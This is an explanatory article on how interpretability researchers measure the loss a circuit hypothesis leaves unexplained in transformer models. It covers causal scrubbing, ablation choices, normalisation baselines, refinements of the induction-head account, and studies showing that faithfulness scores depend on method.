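# What the loss left unexplained by a circuit hypothesis reveals about how a network computes

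## What is the unexplained remainder and how is it measured?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. They typically propose a circuit hypothesis, which is a claim that a small subset of the network's components matters for a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Stronger versions also specify what each component computes. Researchers test a circuit hypothesis by disrupting everything that should not matter if it is true, then measuring how well the network still performs. If the hypothesis were complete and correct, performance would barely change. Usually it falls, and the gap between the disrupted network's performance and the original's is the unexplained remainder.

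The apparent size of that gap depends heavily on how researchers disrupt the network and what they compare the result with.

### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and the network's components take the stream as input and add their results back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the stream at any layer therefore equals the original encoding of the token plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the contributions add up, experimenters can remove or replace one component's contribution without rebuilding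 the rest of the network.

The components are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between token positions, so a head at the last word of a sentence can fetch a name from the beginning. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards but still often studied, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer. Each component's output can reach every component downstream of it, and *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 of these connections. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given text.

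The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is next-token loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which T is the number of tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(actual token | preceding tokens)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. At a single position, the loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, which greatly affects the percentages below.

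### Circuits and the task that made them famous

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. Perhaps the best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measured this behaviour as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

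In their hypothesis, 26 attention heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left. Some heads detect the repetition, and the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name into the prediction. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

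### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation to remove the information it carries. For a name mover head running on the Mary and John prompt, zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many prompts, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, perhaps one about Alice and Bob.

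Replacing a component's output with zero and replacing it with its average are different experiments. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average as a sort of constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. That average keeps the sentence's grammar but carries no information about which name occurred twice.

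*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, favors resampling, which replaces a component's activation with one from a random other input. On its account, "this component doesn't matter" should mean that the component's activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that any value could replace them, since absurdly large values would wreck the model. Resampling tests this because the replacement looks like a normal activation but has no connection to the right answer for the current input. The choice of replacement affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often shift the results significantly.

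### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests a claim about where the computation happens, but not claims about what the circuit's components compute. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method tests both by making every activation swap that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, then measuring the loss.

The post explains the method on a toy model that takes three numbers and predicts a label, true or false. The model has four nodes. Nodes A, B and C feed into D, which determines the output. Suppose a researcher believes that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one of the two answers is yes (a logical OR). The researcher also believes that the third number and node C are irrelevant.

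To make the hypothesis testable, the researcher writes down a graph of the model's actual computation and a graph of the interpretation, whose nodes are human-readable steps such as "is the first number greater than 3?". A mapping pairs each step of the interpretation with a node of the model. The hypothesis marks C as unimportant by leaving it unpaired. The mapping does not specify how A's activation encodes a yes or a no, so the test requires only that any two inputs with the same answer at a step be interchangeable at the matching node.

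The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number greater than 3, so A's activation on one may replace A's activation on the other. D's activations may also be swapped, since the OR is true for both inputs. B's may not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. Where the hypothesis treats something as irrelevant, its replacement may come from any input. This applies to C's activation and to the second and third numbers fed into A.

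Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run, working backwards from the output. Suppose the algorithm has drawn (5, 6, 7), with the label "true", as its reference input. One possible run looks like this:

| Node | What the replacement input must satisfy | Possible draw |
|---|---|---|
| D | First or second number greater than 3, as in the reference input | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | First number greater than 3, as in D's draw | (9, 1, 2) |
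| B | Second number not greater than 3, as in D's draw | (1, 2, 6) |
| C | No condition | (2, 7, 1) |

The algorithm then computes D from these borrowed activations of A, B and C, a combination that no single input would have produced. If the hypothesis is right, D should still behave as it does whenever the OR is true, and the output should still fit the reference label. If A also depends on the third number, the random third number will change A's activation, and the loss will tend to rise.

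The network run with these swaps is called the scrubbed model. The experimenter runs it many times with fresh random draws, measures each loss against the reference input's label, and compares the average loss with the original model's.

### From a loss to a percentage

A bare difference between two losses is hard to judge. An increase of 0.3 could be trivial for one task and ruinous for another. In the longer write-up of the method, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, therefore put the scrubbed loss on a scale between a baseline and the original model:

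loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

For the baseline, they shuffle the labels, so that each of the model's outputs is compared with the correct answer for a random other input. A hypothesis scores 100% if the scrubbed model's average loss equals the original's, and 0% if the scrubbed model does no better than this baseline. They chose this baseline because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and someone with no idea why could only propose that inputs and outputs are unrelated.

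The scrubbed loss can fall outside the range between the original loss and the baseline. If it is lower than the original loss, the percentage exceeds 100%. This might happen if the swaps disable something that hurts performance on the chosen inputs, such as the heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. If the scrubbed loss is higher than the baseline, the percentage is negative. This can happen if the swaps make the model confidently wrong more often than shuffling does. Chan and colleagues therefore call the percentage "an arithmetic aid" for comparing losses and warn that it means little as a fraction, so a score of 80% does not show that anyone understands four fifths of the computation.

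The score also compares averages, so a scrubbed model that does better on some inputs and worse on others can look unchanged. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) offer a stricter version that takes the absolute difference on each input before averaging, so gains on some inputs cannot offset losses on others.

### How the baseline changes the answer

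The choice of baseline can affect loss recovered more than the experiment does. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, might have an original loss of 0.10 and a scrubbed loss of 0.55 under some hypothesis. The model is usually confident, so shuffling the labels turns many of its confident answers into confident mistakes and gives a baseline loss of 4.10. Loss recovered is then (4.10 − 0.55) / (4.10 − 0.10), or 89%.

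If the baseline is instead a guesser that always gives yes and no equal probability, its loss is 0.69, and the same scrubbed model recovers (0.69 − 0.55) / (0.69 − 0.10), or 24%. The network, the hypothesis and the swaps are the same as before, but the scrubbed model now looks only a little better than a coin flip, whereas the first figure made the explanation look nearly finished.

Chan and colleagues tested hypotheses about a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but its scrubbed loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.573 that a well-chosen constant guess would have achieved.

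Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that when a network is usually right and highly confident, shuffling the labels raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis recovers close to 100%. They suggest dividing instead by the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess that follows the overall frequency of each answer. That seems a better default for judging whether a hypothesis captures useful computation. Shuffled labels still work for ranking two hypotheses about the same model on the same data, because the baseline is the same for both.

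### Two other common scores

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else. Wang and colleagues measured it by subtracting the circuit's logit difference from the full model's. Their IOI circuit fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. This percentage also has an unstated baseline, a logit difference of zero, which means no preference between the two names.

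Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, make the baseline explicit:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a performance measure such as the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond what the fully ablated model achieves, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. A score of 1.2 is good if the goal is to find the components that help with a task, but it is as large an error as 0.8 if the goal is to describe everything the model does, including whatever works against the right answer. The benchmark reports separate scores for the two goals, each computed over a range of circuit sizes.

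The remaining common score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the full model gives token t the probability p(t), and the circuit gives it q(t), then

KL divergence = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) )

with the sum running over every possible next token. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that on the IOI prompt the full model gives "Mary" 0.5, "the" 0.4 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives "Mary" 0.5, "the" 0.1 and "John" 0.4. The correct token has the same probability in both, so the next-token loss is 0.69 either way and a comparison of losses shows no remainder. The KL divergence is 0.42, because the circuit has moved a good deal of probability from a harmless alternative to the wrong name.

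*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) already used KL divergence to judge circuits found by an algorithm. Like the other scores, KL divergence is often normalised. Khadka uses 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection, so 1 again means a perfect match and 0 means an empty circuit.

KL divergence catches changes that the loss misses, but it has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues considered comparing full outputs and decided against it. Part of what a model outputs may be noise, and a researcher who scores a circuit on the full output has to explain the noise as well. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would then need a detailed explanation. A good KL score also doesn't guarantee the better circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found pairs of equally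 large circuits in which the one with the better KL score agreed with the full model's answers less often. A different approach is to restate the loss as the amount of training compute that a model would need to reach it.

### What the remainder might be

None of these scores comes with an interpretation attached. Some months after Redwood Research published its method, one of the researchers behind it looked back on the results for the bracket classifier and for induction (the continuation of repeated text) and wrote of the percentages: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Figures around 95% would have suggested an explanation that was basically correct. The actual figures were low enough to leave open whether the explanations were mostly right with some minor factors missing, or basically wrong. The main candidate readings of such a remainder are these:

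- The hypothesis has the main components right, and the remainder is the sum of a great many weak contributions from components outside it.
- The model has backup pathways that take over when an ablation removes the usual route, so the measured loss misstates what each component does in the intact model.
- The model uses a collection of different heuristics on different prompts, and the hypothesis describes only some of them.
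- The model represents more features than its layers have dimensions, so features overlap, and replacing one of them disturbs others.
- The hypothesis is wrong, and whatever performance survives does so for reasons that have little to do with it.
- The swaps put the network into states that it never reaches on ordinary text, and part of the loss is an artefact of the test.

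## What happens to the remainder when a hypothesis is refined?

If a hypothesis leaves out part of the mechanism, adding that part should shrink the remainder. Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on induction, the continuation of repeated text. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the loss, and the researchers revised it until it recovered about 90%.

### The standard account of induction

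At each position in the text, an attention head computes a query (roughly, what to look for), a key (what a query can match) and a value (what the head copies from that position). The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. It attends most to the best matches and copies their values.

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should predict "ley". On the standard account, two heads in different layers produce that prediction:

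1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of the first "ley" now also carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms a query for positions that follow an "urs". The key at "ley" matches.
3. The induction head copies "ley" from that position into the prediction.

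As late as November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* described these two heads as sufficient for induction in a two-layer attention-only model. The Redwood researchers put this account to a harder test by asking whether it explains everything the induction heads in such a model contribute on ordinary web text.

Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. From the attention patterns, they identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head (the first digit is the layer, counting from zero). They scored only predictions made directly after a token on a fixed list. A token made the list if, across the corpus, a simple induction rule predicted its successor better than the token alone did. They didn't check whether induction helped in each passage.

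On these predictions the intact model had a loss of 0.160 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. This increase of 0.053 nats lowers the geometric average probability of the correct token by about 5%. All the percentages that follow use this increase as 100%. This scale is much more demanding than one based on shuffled labels, because the rest of the model keeps working even at 0%.

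### What the standard account recovered

The researchers split the hypothesis into claims about the induction heads' three inputs. The queries and values should depend only on token embeddings, the vectors that first encode each token. The keys should depend only on the previous-token head, which should attend exactly one position back. To test each claim, they replaced everything else that fed into that input with activations from another text.

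The claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries only 51%. With all three applied together, the model recovered 35%, which left 0.034 of the 0.053 nats unexplained. The researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original induction-head paper and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were in roughly the right range.

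The separate shortfalls of 10, 21 and 49 points sum to 80, but the joint shortfall is only 65, so some of the damage overlaps. Once a bad query has sent the head's attention to the wrong place, a bad value does little further damage. The three scores multiply to 36% (0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51), close to the joint score of 35%, as one would expect if each scrub removed a fixed share of the benefit the others had left. Multiplying the separate scores also predicts the joint score to within two points for each of the later hypotheses.

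So the gap between 80 and 65 isn't evidence of a special interaction, such as one input compensating for another. It doesn't rule one out either, since these are averages, and compensation on some predictions could offset compounding errors on others. Because of the gap, the 49 points for queries can't be treated as part of the 65.

### Four refinements

Many heads in layer 0, the first layer, attend a good deal to the current token, which changes that token's representation predictably. Induction heads trained alongside them could learn to use the changed representation as well as the raw embedding. The researchers therefore let the induction heads use the output of every layer-0 head, but took those heads' attention patterns from another text, so that only their average behavior could help. The joint score rose to 62%.

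In the standard account, the model matches a single token. It might do better by matching two, since "D" followed by "urs" is stronger evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. Allowing queries and keys to draw on the current token and the two before it raised the score to 76%. The researchers tried other sets of positions, and this was the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

Three layer-0 heads, most clearly 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attended to all the other occurrences of the word. In the first layer, this gives the same output as attending to the current token alone, because every copy has the same embedding. But swapping in an attention pattern from another text makes the head attend to positions where this text has unrelated words, which destroys information the hypothesis needs.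 When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head untouched in the queries and keys, the score rose to 91%.

**The identity-attention rewrite.** The researchers then replaced that exemption with a claim about what the three copy-attending heads do. They rewrote each head's output as a sum:

output = output if the head attended only to the current token + the difference

For the queries, they kept the first term from the real text and used the difference from another text. They treated the keys and values as in the three-position hypothesis. The score was 86%.

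| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Unexplained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Average layer-0 attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.020 |
| Last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.013 |
| Copy-attending heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.005 |
| Identity-attention rewrite | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.007 |

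The copy-attending heads have a parallel in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), a study of three models with around a billion parameters, reports that a head which only detects duplicate tokens is causally necessary for induction, although the usual screen for induction heads never flags it.

### Why the lower score may be the better one

The hypothesis that scored 91% identifies some heads that matter but leaves their whole computation running, so almost any discovery about what those heads do would be consistent with it. The revised version, which scored 86%, makes the specific claim that these heads might as well attend only to the current token in forming queries. That claim permits more swaps and gives the hypothesis more chances to fail.

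This commitment lowered the score for the queries, where the researchers applied the rewrite, by only one point, from 98% to 97%. Most of the overall drop came from the keys, whose score went back from 97% to 91% because the researchers had returned to the earlier, stricter treatment of them. In this case, the more specific claim about queries clearly justifies losing one point.

A hypothesis under which everything matters leaves nothing to swap, so it recovers 100% of the loss. Under the formal definitions in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, though a useless one. Loss recovered therefore means little without some account of how much the hypothesis allows to be swapped. Redwood Research recommends starting with broad claims that fit the model's behaviour and making them more specific while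 watching the score.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measure this trade-off. They trained GPT-2 small on simple arithmetic and logic problems and proposed intermediate steps that it might be computing. They measure a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs for which it specifies any intermediate steps, and its faithfulness by the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

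On the logic problems, some single hypotheses covered less than half of the inputs at 100% faithfulness, while a combination of two covered 88%. When the researchers required only 80% faithfulness, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not separate better explanations from worse ones. Their measure of strength counts inputs, so it would give the same value to the 91% and 86% induction hypotheses, even though they differ in how much they claim about each head.

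### What the last few points contained

The refined hypothesis recovered 51 of the 65 percentage points that the original left unexplained, while still making fairly specific claims. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the standard account had left out real inputs to the induction heads. The 91% hypothesis recovered five more points, but these are weaker evidence because they came largely from exempting heads from the test.

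The researchers never fully identified the last 9–14%, or 0.005–0.007 nats, but they traced a little of it to irregular behaviour in the previous-token head. In "I've", for example, the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two pieces, and the head at "ve" skips them and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers labelled positions as typical or atypical on this basis and swapped attention patterns only between positions with the same label. This raised the rewrite's score from 86% to 89%, although they considered the two-way split somewhat wrong.

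Even under the hypothesis that recovered 91% of the loss, the swaps disrupted part of the value input, the context-dependent attention of the other four layer-0 heads, and most information from more than three positions back. The missing nine points came from those swaps, but the experiment doesn't show whether they reflect further mechanism or a side effect of swapping. It also used a small model and a favourable selection of tokens, and the researchers report that scoring all tokens lowers the percentage recovered.

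Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, ran a stricter version of the test on what appears to be the same model. They scored every token and averaged the absolute differences in loss. Under this measure, the standard account recovered 28.2%. Adding the effects of layer-0 heads at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%. These steps resemble the earlier refinements, but each left much more unexplained.

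They then looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" and the first piece of "Batiste", where there was no repeated sequence to continue. They proposed that head 1.5 has a second function, which they called parroting. It raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever comes just before them. Adding the paths required for parroting brought the score to 73.5%.

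Extra paths can only make a hypothesis more permissive, so the higher score does not prove that the head is parroting. But the head also attends repeatedly to certain names regardless of context, which suggests the same thing. If the proposal is right, some of the remainder was never part of induction, because the researchers measured everything the head contributes but explained only one of its functions.

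This is partly a dispute about what to call an induction head, since induction can be a real part of what a head does without being most of it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant denies that induction heads exist, if the name means heads whose behaviour is mostly induction. Another guesses that code performing strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of an induction head's effect, and someone replies that this is about right given the causal scrubbing results. The participants still agree that models have much more structure than a random network.

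Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read through failures one by one, which is slow. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a more systematic way to use them. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and tested the hypothesis that one internal location already held the final answer. About 78% of activation swaps at that location had the predicted effect. They then grouped inputs whose activations could stand in for one another. In the group that the hypothesis explained well, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was just C. The failures clustered where "A and B" was true. This suggested that the hypothesis lacked an intermediate variable, so the researchers added one and repeated the process.

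### A head that suppresses copying

Components other than induction heads have also scored well under a loose account and badly under a tight one. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain everything one head in GPT-2 small does across the model's training distribution. The head, number 7 in layer 10, is one of those that lower the correct name's score in the indirect object task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict another "love". The head attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

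To test this account, the researchers removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They let the head draw only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point. From each of those they kept only the part of the output that lowered that same token's score. They measured the result by KL divergence from the intact model:

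effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

This gave 76.9%. For the same intervention, the average change in loss gave 82% and the average absolute change only 45%. Because the head hurts almost as many predictions as it helps, much of its effect cancels out in the average change.

The hypothesis also constrained the head's attention less than it seems to. Restricting the head to strongly predicted tokens still lets it use its real attention weights among them, and those weights may depend on things the hypothesis doesn't mention. With only this restriction, the researchers recovered 95.2%. When they recomputed the attention using only the signal that copy suppression should need, which is how strongly the model is predicting each token, they recovered 25%. Neither test otherwise changed the head's output, so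 95.2% is the fair figure to compare with the 25%.

The tighter score rose to 61% after the researchers included closely related tokens, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. With so many fitted parameters, it is hard to credit the 61% entirely to the explanation. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a participant gives 30–40% for the more specific account, between the two published figures.

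Some other signal in the head's input evidently influences its attention, and McDougall and colleagues could not tell what it represents. They doubt that the head has a different function. Even with the fitted version, the output differed badly from the original model's on 57 of 6,000 predictions. In 39 of these, the head was attending most to a capitalised word, which suggests to them that their method had failed to detect ordinary copy suppression of names. If so, the 77% supports a claim about what the head mostly does, and the 25% shows how little they understood about what determines when it does so.

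### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, extended this kind of test to whole models. They gave a language model summaries of where each head attends and asked it to write a short Python program that reproduces the pattern from the text alone. They then ran GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B with programs replacing some of the learned attention patterns. A program is a very specific hypothesis, since it fixes the whole pattern and can't use anything inside the network. But it covers only where a head attends, and the head's learned values stay in place.

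Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on average, which is a loss increase of about 0.15 nats. The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, so this quarter was the easiest to replace. Many of those heads mainly attend to the first token of the text.

Programs for such heads should be compared with deletion. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than setting their outputs to zero. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. Hayes and colleagues also report that all the models kept their question-answering ability with 30–40% of heads replaced. But in GPT-2 small, deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone, so that result is weak evidence that the programs were right. The programs gave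 higher accuracy than deletion once the replacements reached heads that the benchmarks depend on. A substantial fraction of heads still had no program that matched them well.

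## How much of the remainder comes from the test itself?

Some of the loss in these experiments may come from the swaps themselves. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants disagreed about how much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had suggested that a useful explanation of a large model might have to account for about 99% of its performance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind answered that it matters whether the missing performance comes from a "genuinely different algorithm" or from "clumsiness in our ablations". Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, saw no reason to blame the ablations and thought the loss might just mean that the explanation was importantly wrong.

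Nanda replied that any ablation takes the model somewhat outside its normal operation, but gave examples rather than measurements. Later experiments support this view much more strongly for some kinds of ablation than for others.

### How an ablation can create loss

Ablating a component may give it a value that it never takes on real text. Suppose that a head's outputs, plotted on a plane, form a ring. Their average lies in the empty middle, and zero could lie anywhere. Training has only adjusted the later layers to handle points on the ring, so we can't predict how they will respond if the head's output is replaced with the average or with zero.

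Ablating one component can also change the scale of the others' contributions. Before a component reads the residual stream, the transformer rescales the stream to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 4, and all the other components together contribute a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The stream then has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the others' contribution to 0.6. If the head's outputs average to zero across prompts, mean ablation leaves only the others' contribution, which has length 1 after rescaling. Later components therefore read that contribution at 1.67 times its usual strength.

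Resampling gives the component a value of ordinary size but mixes signals from different texts. On the Mary and John prompt, a head outside the circuit might receive its activation from a prompt in which Alice occurs twice, while the retained heads still carry information about Mary and John. Later components then receive a combination that no single text could have produced.

Nanda also suggested that one head might partly cancel another, so that ablating the first lets the second have its full effect. This example is more ambiguous, because a head that normally cancels another is part of how the model arrives at its answer, and a hypothesis that leaves it out is incomplete.

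*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal representations away from those it forms naturally. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The paper calls a divergence harmless or "pernicious" depending on how the rest of the network responds. An altered activation may stay well inside a region that later layers treat the same way, or it may cross the region's boundary and cause different behaviour.

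Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that nearly every internal intervention is unnatural in this sense. The other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining any one neuron's value, so changing that neuron alone produces a combination that practically never occurs. They think it more useful to separate two ways in which a replacement can cause loss:

- Deletion removes information about the input that later components would have used.
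- Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike any input it met in training.

Only deletion measures how much the model relies on the component. Every common ablation method mixes the two in unknown proportions.

### Why Redwood Research preferred resampling

Redwood Research made three objections to zero and mean ablation in the appendix to its causal scrubbing post. The ring above illustrates the first.

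Second, mean ablation can either worsen or improve measured performance. Their example is a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when a module irrelevant to the task is set to its average value. When the model already guesses too high, the ablation makes its guesses worse, so the module looks useful, but when the model guesses too low, the same ablation improves performance. An artefact of the test can therefore hide a remainder as well as create one.

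Their third objection is that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation the model may depend on. They imagine a model that normally uses modules 1 and 2 but, because its training randomly switched modules off, uses module 3 instead when module 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of module 2 barely reduces performance, so the module looks irrelevant. Resampling gives the model a wrong signal from module 2, and the resulting drop in performance shows that the model was using it.

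Li and Janson would count much of that drop as spoofing. Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the original output is 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. If the classifier is normally 99% sure instead of certain, the two divergences are 0.64 and 4.5.

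Both interventions show that the component matters, but they give different estimates of how much. I think the two groups make opposing recommendations mainly because they are asking different questions. Redwood wanted to test whether a component carries any information relevant to the behaviour, and resampling is a sensitive way to detect it. Li and Janson wanted to know how well the model could do without the component, and for that purpose resampling overstates the loss.

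Redwood also recognised that resampling can produce incoherent combinations of activations. When a hypothesis marks several activations as irrelevant, the experimenter can take them all from one other text or each from a different text. Sampling them separately tests a more specific claim, but Redwood did not do this for every irrelevant activation. They expected that doing so would produce very high loss, and they wanted the model's inputs to keep some of their usual correlations, though they weren't sure which ones matter. A causal scrubbing score therefore depends partly on a choice that the informal hypothesis may not address.

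### What happened to the published scores

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders reran the tests behind several published circuits. Their paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, lists six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths from input to output
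- what replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads outside the circuit, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The hypothesis also specifies connections between heads, but ablating whole heads leaves every connection among the retained heads in place, including some that the hypothesis excludes. When Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded connections instead, the score rose to around 150%. If the aim is to reproduce the model, this overshoot of about 50 points is a far larger error than the original 13-point shortfall.

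Other changes also moved the score. Resampling gave lower figures than mean ablation, as did ablating at every token position. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher figures than dividing one average by another. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement averages. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over only a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, and that a larger sample washes these out. If so, part of the original shortfall was spoofing. (The results also vary a great deal from prompt to prompt.)

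The second circuit completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside functions. A four-layer attention-only model is given a function's arguments and a partly written description, and has to name the next argument. In the original test, which resampled whole heads at all positions, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%, so there seemed to be no remainder. The score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues resampled connections instead of heads, and again when they restricted the circuit to its stated token positions. For connections, mean ablation gave a much better score than resampling.

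Geng and colleagues later tested the connections in the same docstring circuit, also by resampling. The circuit matched the intact model's answer on only 34% of prompts. This measure differs slightly from the one behind the original 58%, but the result supports the same conclusion.

These low scores are at least partly due to the hypothesis itself. It originally specified connections and positions, so a test that respects both is fairer. Miller and colleagues conclude that the model does significant computation at positions the hypothesis leaves out. The looser test did not reveal that the hypothesis was missing this mechanism.

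A third circuit gives a clearer example of loss that the test creates. The language model Pythia-2.8B can recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to about 33%, the same as random guessing. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit score 0%. The replacement activations always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they push the model towards a specific wrong answer. Losing the information explains only the fall to 33%, and the false information in the replacement explains the rest.

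### How the ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results: "The ablation partly determines the task." On the Mary and John prompt, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Under mean ablation, averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which one. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit has to supply it. A circuit that does well under mean ablation may therefore do badly under zero ablation simply because the task is harder.

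They demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know exactly how the network works. One Tracr model computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential.

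An earlier study had included this connection in the correct circuit, and three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling appeared to fail when judged against that circuit. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, and had the algorithms work with connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

A set of prompts therefore has no single best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. The reference texts matter as much as the method. Mean ablation over general web text would also remove most of the information that a name should come next, so the circuit's task would be closer to its task under zero ablation.

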